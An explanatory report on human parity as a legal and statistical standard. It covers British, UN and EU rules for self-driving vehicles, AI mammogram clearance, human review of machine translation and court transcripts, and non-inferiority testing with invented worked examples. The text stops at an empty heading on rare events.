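# Human parity as a legal standard, and how parity claims are tested

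## What a human-parity rule is and what it must measure

Human parity is the claim that a machine performs a stated task at least as well as a stated group of people. Researchers and companies have made this claim about translation, speech transcription, reading medical scans and driving. Some laws let an automated system do a person's work once it performs as well as a person would, while others require a qualified human to check the work however good the machine becomes.

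British law on self-driving vehicles belongs to the first group. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to draw up principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, and to frame them so that approved vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes "careful and competent" as the legal benchmark for human driving. A court applies that benchmark to one driver on one occasion, but to apply it to a fleet, someone has to decide which drivers to compare the vehicles with, on which roads, by what measure and with how much certainty.

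People disagree about how good a "careful and competent" driver is. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), DG Cities and Reed Mobility held six workshops with 84 members of the public in Leicester, Stirling and Norfolk. In Stirling, some participants put the careful and competent driver among the best 5% in the country, while another thought half of all drivers would qualify. The share of those surveyed who called the standard reasonable rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. The researchers thought this was partly because they had shown people a graph that placed the standard well above the average driver.

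The choice of human driver for comparison can decide whether a vehicle passes. Average drivers include drunk, tired and distracted ones, so a vehicle could beat the average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, lists three standards that the Law Commissions, the official law-reform bodies, had proposed: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause a fault accident, and the average driver, whom the vehicle would have to beat overall. The Department's draft calls for comparison with British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey traffic rules. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is more specific in its planned assessment of automated lane-keeping systems, where it defines a careful and competent driver as one proficient enough to enter the training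 programme for driving examiners.

The comparison also depends on where the vehicle drives. A vehicle that kept to the safest roads would compare well with the national average even if it drove no better than anyone else on those roads. In its draft, the Department therefore asks for "comparable locations and circumstances". RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warned the government that aggregate comparisons can hide important differences, because human performance varies with experience, impairment and conditions.

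The Department's draft judges vehicles by how they drive rather than by how often they crash. It looks at behaviours such as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards and adapting to the state of the road. The Department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out because British trials are too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term, and crash figures arrive too late for the minister who must approve the vehicle. It expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers, a plausible assumption that only crash records can check.

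### The five parts of a parity claim

Any parity claim involves choosing a task, a measure, a human baseline, a reference standard and a required level of certainty, even if the claimant doesn't state these choices.

The *task* is the work that both sides do, including the kinds of case and the working conditions. A translation system that matches people on news articles may not match them on patient leaflets. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about claims of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. A definition that requires a system to match human performance does not specify which tasks to use, how to combine the scores, or what counts as success. The claimant chooses all three, and the results are only as general as the set of tasks chosen.

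The *measure* is the score itself, such as crashes per million miles, the share of tumours found or a reader's rating of a translation.

The *human baseline* is the group of people the machine is compared with and the conditions they worked in. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions and tools as the machine. That is a sensible baseline for general mental abilities, but it would not help a hospital that wants to know how the machine compares with radiologists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. It also asks for the testing conditions, which can include pay, presumably because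 people who earn a bonus for correct answers may try harder.

Even once the people are chosen, their answers can be combined into a single human score in different ways. Suppose three people each answer correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. Their average is 80%, but a majority vote among them is right about 90% of the time, so a machine that scores 85% beats the average but not the vote. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of tests of language understanding, asks researchers to disclose which method they used and to publish each person's answers, so that others can recalculate the human score and see the gap between the best and worst participants. It concludes that the claims of superhuman performance made at the time lacked adequate grounds.

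The *reference standard* is the answer that counts as correct for both the human and the machine. For a scan, it might be a biopsy, a diagnosis made a year later or the opinion of a panel of doctors. For a speech recording, it is a transcript, usually typed by another person. If the reference is human opinion, a machine that spots something the panel missed is marked wrong. Crash statistics also have gaps. The Department for Transport acknowledges that its figures may not represent the full range of collisions in Great Britain, and that problems at some police forces have made local comparisons less reliable.

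The *required certainty* covers how strong the evidence must be and how large a shortfall the rule allows. Statisticians call the largest allowed shortfall the non-inferiority margin. A tie on 20 cases is much weaker evidence of equality than a tie on 20,000.

### Sensitivity, specificity and word error rate

Three measures recur in the evidence on medical imaging and transcription. Two of them are sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a reader correctly flags, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that the reader correctly clears. In an invented set of 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 show a lung tumour. A program flags 87 of those 100, so its sensitivity is 87%. It clears 810 of the other 900, which are healthy, so its specificity is 90%, and the remaining 90 healthy patients get a false alarm.

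Either figure alone can mislead. A program that flagged every film would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Overall accuracy can also mislead when disease is rare. If only 5 people in 1,000 have a tumour, a program that clears everyone is 99.5% accurate but misses every tumour. The proportion of sick patients also affects how often a flag is correct. In the invented set, the program flags 177 films, and about half of them show a tumour. If only 10 patients in 1,000 had a tumour, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 108 flags, and only about one in twelve would be correct.

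Word error rate (WER) scores a transcript against a reference transcript. It adds up the words that the transcriber substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a pharmacist says, "take one tablet at night and do not drink alcohol", which is ten words. One system produces "take a tablet each night and do not drink any alcohol". It has substituted two words and inserted one, so its WER is 3/10, or 30%. A second system produces "take one tablet each night and do drink the alcohol". It has substituted one word, deleted "not" and inserted "the", so its WER is also 30%, but its transcript could hurt someone, while the first is harmless. Because WER gives every word the same weight, parity in WER doesn't show whether the machine's mistakes are as serious as a person's. WER can also exceed 100%, because a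 system can insert any number of extra words.

### How one change reverses the verdict

The X-ray program can also show how much a parity claim depends on each of its five parts. The program's developer claims parity with radiologists. The task is to find tumours on standard chest X-rays, the measure is sensitivity, and the baseline is ten general radiologists who read the films alone at their normal pace. The reference standard is a later CT scan, which gives a far more detailed picture. The certainty required is minimal, since the program only has to score at least as high as the radiologists' average on this one set. The program flags 87 of the 100 tumours and the radiologists flag 84 on average, so the claim succeeds. Each later row of the table changes only one part.

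| Part changed | Program | Radiologists | Parity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 of 100 | 84 of 100 | Yes |
| Task: films from portable bedside machines | 74 of 100 | 81 of 100 | No |
| Measure: specificity | 810 of 900 | 846 of 900 | No |
| Baseline: chest specialists | 87 of 100 | 91 of 100 | No |
| Reference standard: a panel's opinion of the film | 72 of 90 | 81 of 90 | No |
| Certainty: 95% confidence of being at most two points worse | 87 of 100 | 84 of 100 | No |

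The change of reference standard is the least obvious. Three senior radiologists now set the standard by voting on the X-rays without seeing the CT scans. They miss 20 of the 100 real tumours and see tumours on 10 healthy films, so 90 films count as diseased. The program had found 18 of the 20 faint tumours that the panel missed, and now gets no credit for them. The ten radiologists' score goes up because they tend to see what the panel sees, including most of its false alarms.

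In the last row the scores stay the same but the rule is stricter. With a sample of only 100 tumours, the program's true sensitivity could lie anywhere from about 80% to 94%, even if the radiologists' 84% were exact. The program fails because 80% is more than two points below 84%. With 200 tumours and the same 87% score, the lower end would rise to just above 82% and the program would pass.

### Four kinds of rule

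A *parity rule* lets a machine replace a person once it matches human performance, as the British rule for vehicles does. Anyone applying such a rule needs an answer for all five parts.

A *fixed-threshold rule* sets a required score and needs no human baseline. In *TV Access for People who are Deaf or Hard of Hearing*, Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, requires live English captions to score at least 98 under the NER model, which weights errors by how much they damage the meaning. Human captioners may struggle to reach that score.

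A *human-review rule* requires a qualified person to check a machine's work, however well the machine performs on tests. For example, the US health regulation *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR) requires a hospital to have a qualified human translator review a machine translation when, among other cases, the text is critical to a patient's rights or accuracy is essential.

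A *review-date rule* keeps people in place for now and sets a date for reassessing the machines. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 1260/2012* (2012) requires applicants for a unitary patent, which covers many EU countries at once, to supply a full translation during a transitional period. Its recitals rule out automated translation for this purpose. After six years, and then every two years, independent experts evaluate whether "high quality" machine translation is available. The system started on 1 June 2023, according to the European Patent Office, so the first evaluation is due in 2029. The translation requirement lapses after 12 years, in 2035, even if the experts are still dissatisfied.

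### Replacing a person and assisting one

A parity rule concerns a machine that works without the person. Many studies instead test whether people do better with the machine's help. People often cite these studies to argue for replacement, but the results alone cannot support that argument.

Suppose a weaker X-ray program finds 75 of the 100 tumours, against the radiologists' 84, including 9 that a typical radiologist missed. If the radiologist reviews the program's flags and accepts those nine, together they find 93. A study could truthfully report that the program raised sensitivity from 84% to 93%, even though the program alone misses nine more tumours than the radiologist. The study would also have to report how many of the program's false alarms the radiologist accepted.

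Crash figures from cars in which an attentive driver supervises the software also call for caution, because they measure the driver and the software together, while British authorisation is for vehicles that no human driver is monitoring.

Conversely, a machine's lead over individual people does not prove that they have nothing to add. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025) compared people with a machine at face recognition. Most participants scored below the machine, but some who were substantially worse than it still made the result more accurate when the researchers combined their judgements with its output. Using the machine's decision alone was better only when a person's skill fell below a certain level. On those results, the machine would pass a parity test against the median participant, but an agency that then dismissed all its human examiners could lose accuracy.

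## What the laws say

Of the fields covered here, only driving has laws that make human performance the test a machine must pass. Even there, Britain, the United Nations and the European Union describe the human driver differently, and all three leave much of the comparison to the manufacturer or to the official who approves the vehicle. In medical imaging, one company now holds a certificate to clear some mammograms without a radiologist. For translation and court records, American rules and bills mostly make a person responsible for checking the machine's work, and none sets a score at which the checking can stop.

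### Britain: two aims and ten principles

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a vehicle that the minister considers to pass a "self-driving test". The vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally, and the Act defines these terms without mentioning human drivers. A vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is watching it or the road so that they can step in at once. "Safely" means "to an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

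The Act applies the human comparison through the statement of safety principles, which the minister must write and then have "particular regard" to when judging whether a vehicle is safe. The statement must aim for both parity with careful and competent drivers and better road safety in Great Britain than there would have been without these vehicles.

A vehicle can meet one aim and miss the other. Suppose it drives better than the average motorist but worse than a careful one. If it mostly replaces average motorists, casualties fall, which meets the second aim but not the first. A vehicle that drives as well as a careful motorist could still increase the number of crashes if it is so convenient that people give up trains and buses for it, because traffic would grow. The section of the Act that sets the aims does not define "better", so it leaves open whether to count crashes per mile or in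 total.

Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement before it takes effect, and the minister cannot authorise any vehicle until then. Later revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects. A future government could therefore tighten or loosen the principles without winning a vote, provided it still framed them around the two aims.

Each authorisation must specify the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle passes the test, so a car might qualify for motorways but not for town centres. The minister may suspend or withdraw an authorisation after a single traffic infraction by the vehicle, but does not have to. In principle, this is harsher than the rules for human drivers, who rarely lose their licence over one minor offence.

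The Department for Transport published its draft statement on 17 June 2026. The Act allowed a higher standard than that of careful and competent drivers, but the Department chose one "equivalent" to theirs and called it a minimum. It gave three main reasons: nobody had defined a higher standard, the UN rules also use equivalence, and extra national requirements would probably delay the vehicles and any safety benefits they bring.

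Most of the draft's ten principles describe ordinary good driving, such as obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, keeping control, responding early to hazards, adapting to road and weather conditions, behaving predictably, and taking care around vulnerable road users and the emergency services. The ninth requires a vehicle to drive itself only within the limits it was designed for. Under the sixth, vehicles should improve road safety for everyone without disproportionately increasing the risk to any one group. A vehicle that prevented injuries to many car passengers but hit more cyclists could therefore fail the sixth principle even if total casualties fell.

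Only principle 10 mentions human drivers. It sets a baseline of unimpaired, law-abiding British drivers, but it applies only when someone judges a vehicle by comparison with people or uses data derived from them. None of the ten principles requires such a comparison. The baseline is also slightly lower than "careful and competent", because it does not exclude unskilled drivers. For example, it includes a nervous driver who passed the test last week but is sober, attentive and under the speed limit.

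The Department left out a numerical target partly because British data is scarce and crash figures take time to arrive. A target, whether a cut in collisions or a match with the safest few per cent of drivers, would also need a benchmark. Safety varies so much between types of road that a fair benchmark would require local figures, which are often too sparse. The Department also worried that a target might be impossible to meet. Instead, the minister will look at evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and decide whether a vehicle's responses are, in the draft's words, "safe, timely and contextually appropriate".

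Crash figures have a role after approval. The minister must report every year on how the authorised fleet is performing and how far it is meeting the two aims.

None of this was in operation when the draft came out. In June 2026 the official text of the Act still marked the whole authorisation scheme as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the secondary legislation the scheme needs.

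### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (ADS), which perform the whole driving task while engaged. The rules come in two parallel texts, a UN Regulation and a global technical regulation. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an overview by lawyers at the firm Covington, the UN Regulation binds the places that apply it, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, which recognise one another's approvals. The global technical regulation is a template for a broader group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Each government in that group decides whether to put it into domestic law. The binding text is UN Regulation No. 185, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the template as GTR No. 26.

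The binding text requires, "as a general concept", that a system be no less safe than "a competent and careful human driver". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed change to the official guidance that would explain what the "general concept" means in practice. Manufacturers would explain how they determined what a competent and careful driver does and how they applied the idea, allowing for national differences. They could construct a reference driver and compare the system with it, work from a list of good driving behaviours, or do both. The guidance would not rank these approaches. The manufacturer would therefore choose the human baseline and the measure, two of the five parts of a parity claim, and the authority would decide whether the choice was reasonable.

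The main proof is a "safety case", a structured document of claims, arguments and evidence. A manufacturer might claim, for instance, that its system gives way to pedestrians at least as reliably as a careful driver. It would argue that a certain set of crossings covers the situations the vehicle will meet, and supply the results from simulation, test track and road. Depending on the country, a type-approval authority or another designated assessor reviews the case. The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system, monitor its vehicles after sale and report significant safety events.

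Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on these processes than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). This approach suits a technology that differs greatly between manufacturers, but two authorities could disagree about the same safety case. Because countries recognise one another's approvals, a manufacturer could in principle apply to the authority it expected to be easier to persuade.

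The Regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on about 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object. The United Nations (2026) sent them formal notice on 30 July, and they have six months from then to object. The Department for Transport also expects the Regulation to take effect in early 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported at the time of the vote that this would happen in roughly one month, but the formal notice is the document with legal weight. Once the Regulation is in force, a self-driving car in Britain would face the UN requirements at type approval, the technical check on a vehicle's design, before facing the minister's self-driving test.

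The United States, by contrast, had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech, even though Waymo's driverless cars had covered tens of millions of miles there by early 2025. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA (2026), invited public comments on the draft template to help the government form its position, including on how the template might relate to future American rules.

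### The EU's figure for deaths per hour

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets binding EU rules for driverless vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, those that run between fixed points, and cars that park themselves. A manufacturer must show that its vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as an overall risk higher than that of "a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations.

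That definition does not specify how well the person drives. A technical annex requires manufacturers to set their own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data where they exist, the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles", and the state of the technology. The first two imply different human baselines. Accident data reflect average drivers, so they set an easier target than competent and careful driving.

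A footnote to the annex suggests 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in every ten million hours, as an "indicative" criterion for bringing comparable services to market. The figure is based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. It is not a limit, since the footnote says only that it "could be considered" and allows other metrics and methods if the manufacturer can show that the risk is not unreasonable.

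A new service would take a long time to log ten million hours. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each running ten hours a day, would log about 5.5 million hours a year, and if it exactly met the criterion, it would average one death about every 22 months. A manufacturer seeking its first approval cannot have such a record, so it must support the figure with simulation and tests. Counting by the hour also favours slow vehicles. A shuttle averaging 25 km/h would meet the criterion with one death per 250 million kilometres, while a truck averaging 75 km/h would have to cover 750 million kilometres per death.

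The regulation also has performance requirements that don't depend on a comparison with human drivers. At speeds up to 60 km/h in town or on rural roads, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist who crosses at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the person until late, the vehicle must cut its impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

For a road user who cuts in front, the required performance follows from a formula. The time to collision (TTC) is how long the two would take to collide if neither changed speed. The vehicle must avoid a crash whenever the TTC at the moment of the cut-in is longer than

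TTC = v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

where v is the closing speed, β is the vehicle's maximum braking, ρ is the delay before it starts to brake, and τ is the time it needs to reach full braking. The first term comes from the distance needed to shed the closing speed, v²/2β, divided by v. For a vehicle whose passengers wear seat belts, the regulation sets β at 6 metres per second squared, ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, the result is 1.64 seconds. The rule applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

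A delay of 0.1 seconds is much shorter than a person's reaction time. The same regulation uses a reaction time of 1.5 seconds for approaching traffic when a driverless vehicle turns in front of it. Someone with that reaction time and the same brakes would need about three seconds to avoid the cut-in, so the regulation requires more than human parity in this situation. A manufacturer may depart from the regulation's values, but it must document its own assumptions, support them with data from vehicles in service, and show that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk.

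A national type-approval authority decides whether to grant approval. It or its technical service audits the manufacturer's safety management, spot-checks the safety arguments, and tests the system in the most relevant traffic scenarios. Approval means that the authority accepts the remaining risk for the vehicle's entry into service, while the manufacturer stays responsible for safety over the system's lifetime.

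*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (March 2026) amended these rules but kept the definition of unreasonable risk and the fatality figure. Its main purpose was to begin lifting a cap of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle, starting with cars that park themselves. While parking, these cars may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with a person or obstacle in their path. A requirement this strict is feasible at parking speeds, where a car can nearly always stop in time, but almost no vehicle could meet it on the open road, whether driven by a person or a computer.

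Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring the new UN Regulation into its approval system soon after adoption. If the EU does this without changing its 2022 definition, European law will have two human standards, a competent and careful driver and an unspecified manual driver.

### A certificate to clear mammograms

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram independently, a practice called double reading. On 2 September 2026 Vara, a company in Berlin, announced that it had received a CE certificate for software that can report some mammograms as normal without a radiologist looking at them. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026) reported a claim by Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, that no other breast-screening AI had such clearance. The certificate allows Vara to sell the software in the EU for a stated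 purpose. The software is in Class IIb, the second-highest of the EU's four risk classes for medical devices.

The software may clear only the examinations it classifies as clearly normal, and everything else goes to a radiologist. It never diagnoses cancer by itself, so its task is much narrower than a radiologist's, which also narrows any parity claim about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 women attend screening and 600 of them have cancer. The software clears 50,000 women, including six with cancer. No radiologist reads those six mammograms, but two radiologists might also have missed some of the cancers. A fair comparison would count how many of the six double reading would have found, and any cancers that radiologists found in the remaining examinations because they had more time for each.

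Vara's best-known evidence comes from PRAIM, a large study of how radiologists in the German screening programme performed with the software's support. The radiologists remained responsible for every mammogram, so the study is only indirect evidence about replacing them, which the new certificate covers for one group of patients.

Vara also runs a monitoring system, ATMON, at each screening site. It tracks changes in the mammography equipment, the cancer detection rate, the share of women called back for further tests, and the software's operating threshold. If a safety measure moves outside its preset limits, ATMON can stop automatic clearing at that site and send all examinations back to radiologists. This should catch a sudden fault, such as one caused by a new scanner. Missed cancers are harder to spot, because a cancer in a woman the software has cleared may be found only when she develops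 symptoms or returns for her next screening. By then, the software could have cleared thousands of other women.

The certificate governs what Vara may sell, but it does not require screening programmes to buy the software or give up double reading. Any change in practice therefore depends on each programme's rules about who must read a mammogram.

### Translation

Under the US health regulation on language access, 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), a hospital or other covered body must have a qualified translator review a machine translation if the text is critical, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. This requirement applies however accurate the machine translation is. In *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, a summary from the law firm Sheppard Mullin, Nguyen (2026) writes that many healthcare documents are likely to meet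 at least one of these conditions.

The covered body makes the first decision about whether a document needs review, and the Office for Civil Rights at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) oversees the regulation. *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter from the office to covered bodies, explains how it interprets the requirement. In an emergency, staff may use a machine translation first, but a qualified translator must check it as soon as practicable. If a text needs no review, staff should warn patients that the translation may contain errors. The letter is guidance and does not bind the public, and its advice to warn patients goes further than the regulation. According to Nguyen, HHS had decided in May 2024 not to require hospitals to notify patients about machine translation, and had rejected a request to require human review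 of every machine-translated text.

The regulation sets a standard for the human reviewer but doesn't specify a score. A qualified translator must have demonstrated proficiency in both written languages, follow the profession's ethics, and be able to translate accurately and impartially, without changes, omissions, or additions, while keeping the tone and emotional level of the original. The regulator warns hospitals not to rely on bilingual employees' own claims of proficiency. Good translators sometimes fail to meet the standard of "without changes, omissions, or additions" if it is taken literally, yet the regulation doesn't require a second person to check a qualified translator's work. Machine translation would still need the human review even if the machine made fewer errors than the translator.

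A California bill, AB 1242, would exclude AI without human review from the definitions of "qualified interpreter" and "qualified translator". It was pending in the state senate in May 2026. An existing California law, AB 3030, requires a disclaimer on AI communications that no human has reviewed, but it doesn't require human review.

The federal regulation took effect in July 2024, and the regulator gave covered bodies until July 2025 to fully implement its language requirements. Courts have blocked parts of the wider 2024 rule that contains these requirements, but in May 2026 Nguyen described the review of machine translations as a current requirement.

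The European rule on unitary patents provides for expert evaluation of machine translation, but its test of "high quality" does not compare machines with human translators. The duty to file a full translation lapses in 2035, possibly before anyone has tested whether machines translate patents as well as people do.

### Court records

American courts need an exact record of what people say, because a few words can decide an appeal. The *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from U.S. Senator Roger Wicker, would set up a task force to study whether software should help produce that record. The bill would neither permit nor forbid such software, and it contains no accuracy threshold.

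The task force would have 15 members and report within 18 months. Its questions include whether the software affects the accuracy of transcripts, whether it alters the words of people with an accent, a dialect or a speech impediment, and whether it would raise or lower costs for the parties. It would also consider whether a transcript should carry a permanent mark showing that AI had produced or changed it. The question about accuracy has no stated baseline, so the task force would have to choose one, such as a transcript made by a court reporter taking notes in the room, by a typist working from a recording, or by software and then corrected by a reporter.

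Its membership could influence that choice. The 11 members from outside the federal government could not work for or be paid by companies that develop or sell AI. At least one would have to come from a professional association that specialises in making court records, whose members may have their own financial interest in the outcome. The bill also defines "automatic speech recognition technology" as technology that works without artificial intelligence, and puts modern systems under "AI speech-to-text technology", although engineers generally use the first term for both.

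The Minnesota Legislature's draft *Human Oversight in Creation of Official Verbatim Court Records* would prohibit using AI output as the sole basis for an official court record. A qualified court reporter would have to monitor the software live or review its output afterwards, verify that the transcript reflects the spoken words, "context, and intent", and certify the result. Courts could not use the software for official records until the state's supreme court had set out procedures for this oversight. The draft would apply to records created from 1 January 2027.

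The wording leaves some doubt about who could do the checking. The definition of human oversight allows for a court reporter, a transcriber or other authorised court staff, but the clauses that impose the duty mention only a qualified court reporter. If the narrower wording applied, a court with no reporter available could not use the software for its official records, however accurate it was.

Under the draft, the reporter's verified record would also take precedence wherever the software's output differed from it. This would give lawyers and judges a single text to rely on. It would also make the reporter's version the reference standard, so a court would have to check both versions against the audio to find out which was more accurate.

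## The statistics of showing equality

British law requires self-driving vehicles to be "at least as safe as" careful and competent drivers. Evidence for such a claim has to show equality, but most familiar statistical tests are designed to detect differences. Researchers often announce parity after finding no significant difference, but that result does not establish parity.

### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

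An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that human and machine perform equally well. The researcher calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the data. If the answer is below 5%, the researcher calls the gap significant and rejects the assumption. If it is above 5%, the researcher does not reject the assumption, perhaps only because the study was too small to detect a real gap.

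Suppose radiologists find 87% of cancers and a program finds 77%, so the program misses nearly twice as many. A study that tests each on a separate set of 50 cancers has about a one-in-four chance of a significant result. The rest of the time, the researchers will report "no significant difference." Smaller studies are more likely to produce this result, so a developer who wants it has a reason to keep the study small.

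Treating a non-significant difference as evidence of equality is an old and common mistake. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. A calculation had suggested that the researchers needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100, which gave them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates. *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, a paper on comparing hospitals, cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 medical studies from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence after a test found no significant difference. Microsoft's researchers used the same reasoning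 in their definition of human parity when they claimed to have reached it in machine translation in 2018.

### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

A better approach starts from the confidence interval, a range of values for the true difference that are compatible with the data. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true difference. A small study gives a wide interval, which shows how imprecise its estimate is.

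No study can prove exact equality, because even a huge one leaves a confidence interval of some width. Researchers therefore choose a margin, Δ, and try to show that any shortfall is smaller than Δ. In the table, *d* is the machine's true score minus the human score, and a higher score is better. The null hypothesis is the possibility the data must rule out.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Claim | The claim succeeds if the 95% interval lies |
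|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority | *d* ≤ 0 | *d* > 0 | entirely above 0 |
| Non-inferiority | *d* ≤ −Δ | *d* > −Δ | entirely above −Δ |
| Equivalence | *d* ≤ −Δ or *d* ≥ Δ | −Δ < *d* < Δ | entirely between −Δ and Δ |

These interval rules come from the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which covers trials of medicines. Under each rule, the chance of wrongly accepting a treatment exactly on the boundary is at most 2.5%. However, *Through the looking glass*, an introduction to non-inferiority, notes that equivalence trials typically use 90% intervals, which are narrower and so easier to fit inside the margin.

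Non-inferiority suits most parity rules because a better machine is acceptable. A law that requires proof of "at least as good" with no margin sets Δ to zero, which makes the test a superiority test. A machine exactly as good as people would then pass only about one time in 40.

### A worked example

Radiologists find 174 of 200 cancers, or 87%. A program reads a separate sample of 200 and finds 170, or 85%. The observed difference is −2 points, and the usual approximate 95% interval is

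*d* ± 1.96 × √[*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)/*n* + *p*ₘ(1 − *p*ₘ)/*n*]

where *p*ₕ and *p*ₘ are the human and machine scores and *n* is the number of cancers in each sample. The square root comes to √(0.1131/200 + 0.1275/200), or 0.0347. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 6.8 points, so the interval runs from −8.8 to +4.8. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant. It also extends well below −5, so the program fails a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin. The next table keeps the scores at 87% and 85% and changes only the size of the samples.

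| Cancers in each sample | 95% interval, in points | Significant difference? | Non-inferior at 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −8.8 to +4.8 | No | No |
| 2,000 | −4.15 to +0.15 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | −2.96 to −1.04 | Yes, the program is worse | Yes |

The two verdicts in the last row are compatible, because one concerns whether there is a difference and the other concerns its size. The program is almost certainly worse than the radiologists, and almost certainly by less than five points. A true difference can still be small enough not to matter, as Axelsson (2025) points out in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*.

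Small studies can also fail a program that is as good as the radiologists. If the program really found 87% of cancers, the same as the radiologists, it would fail the five-point test about two times in three with 200 cancers in each sample. To give it a 90% chance of passing, the researchers would need about 950 cancers in each. At six cancers per 1,000 women screened, that means screening nearly 160,000 women for each sample, which is why many researchers use stored collections with extra cancers added.

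It helps when both sides read the same cases, because neither can draw an easier set. Suppose the radiologists and the program read the same 200 cancers, with 14 that only the radiologists found and 10 that only the program found. The interval for the difference narrows to between −6.8 and +2.8 percentage points. If those proportions held, about 510 shared cancers would be enough to pass, compared with about 1,030 in each of two separate samples.

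### Who should choose the margin

A difference of five percentage points in detection rate can affect many patients. In a hypothetical screening programme with 6,000 cancers a year, radiologists who find 87% miss 780. Software that finds 82% misses 1,080, or 38% more. The 300 additional women would learn of their cancer later, some of them too late for the best treatment.

No formula can determine how many extra misses are acceptable. The European Medicines Agency's draft calls for a justification based on knowledge of the disease and patients' experiences, and recommends consulting experts or patient representatives. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, a review of such trials for new drugs, warns that what counts as an important difference varies between patients and clinicians, and may be smaller than the margin the trial's designers chose. A developer gains from a wide margin and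 suffers little of the harm from misses, so a regulator that has heard from patients should choose the margin.

The margin should also be set before anyone sees the results, because someone who has seen an interval ending at −4.15 can always find reasons for a margin of five. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages setting or changing a margin after the results are in, and says it is rarely acceptable to relabel a failed superiority trial as a test of non-inferiority.

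The expense of larger trials also pushes margins wider. Cutting the margin from five points to one would reduce the tolerated extra misses in the invented programme from 300 to 60, but it would multiply the number of cancers needed by 25, to about 24,000 in each sample. Where no feasible trial could meet a justified margin, the draft tells researchers to admit this rather than adopt "an arbitrary achievable margin". It accepts that a treatment's other proven advantages may be worth a modest loss of effectiveness, but researchers may not assume those advantages beforehand to widen the margin. Applied to software, the same rule would prevent a developer from widening the margin because the program is expected to save radiologists' time.

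Margins can also add up. If one program passes a five-point test against radiologists, and a second passes a five-point test against the first, the second could be almost ten points worse than the radiologists. Axelsson describes this problem in medicine, where critics call it "biocreep". Software is especially prone to it because developers release new versions often and may test each one only against the previous one. Testing every version against people would prevent it.

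Careless measurement is another danger. In a superiority trial, it usually hides the effect the researchers hope to find, so they have a reason to avoid it. In a non-inferiority trial, it can make two unequal treatments look alike. Suppose people rate human and machine translations, and the human ones truly deserve scores eight points higher. If the raters answer half the items at random, the expected gap shrinks to four points, and a machine that should fail a five-point test may pass. A larger sample does not remove this error, because it only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong figure.

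### Rare events

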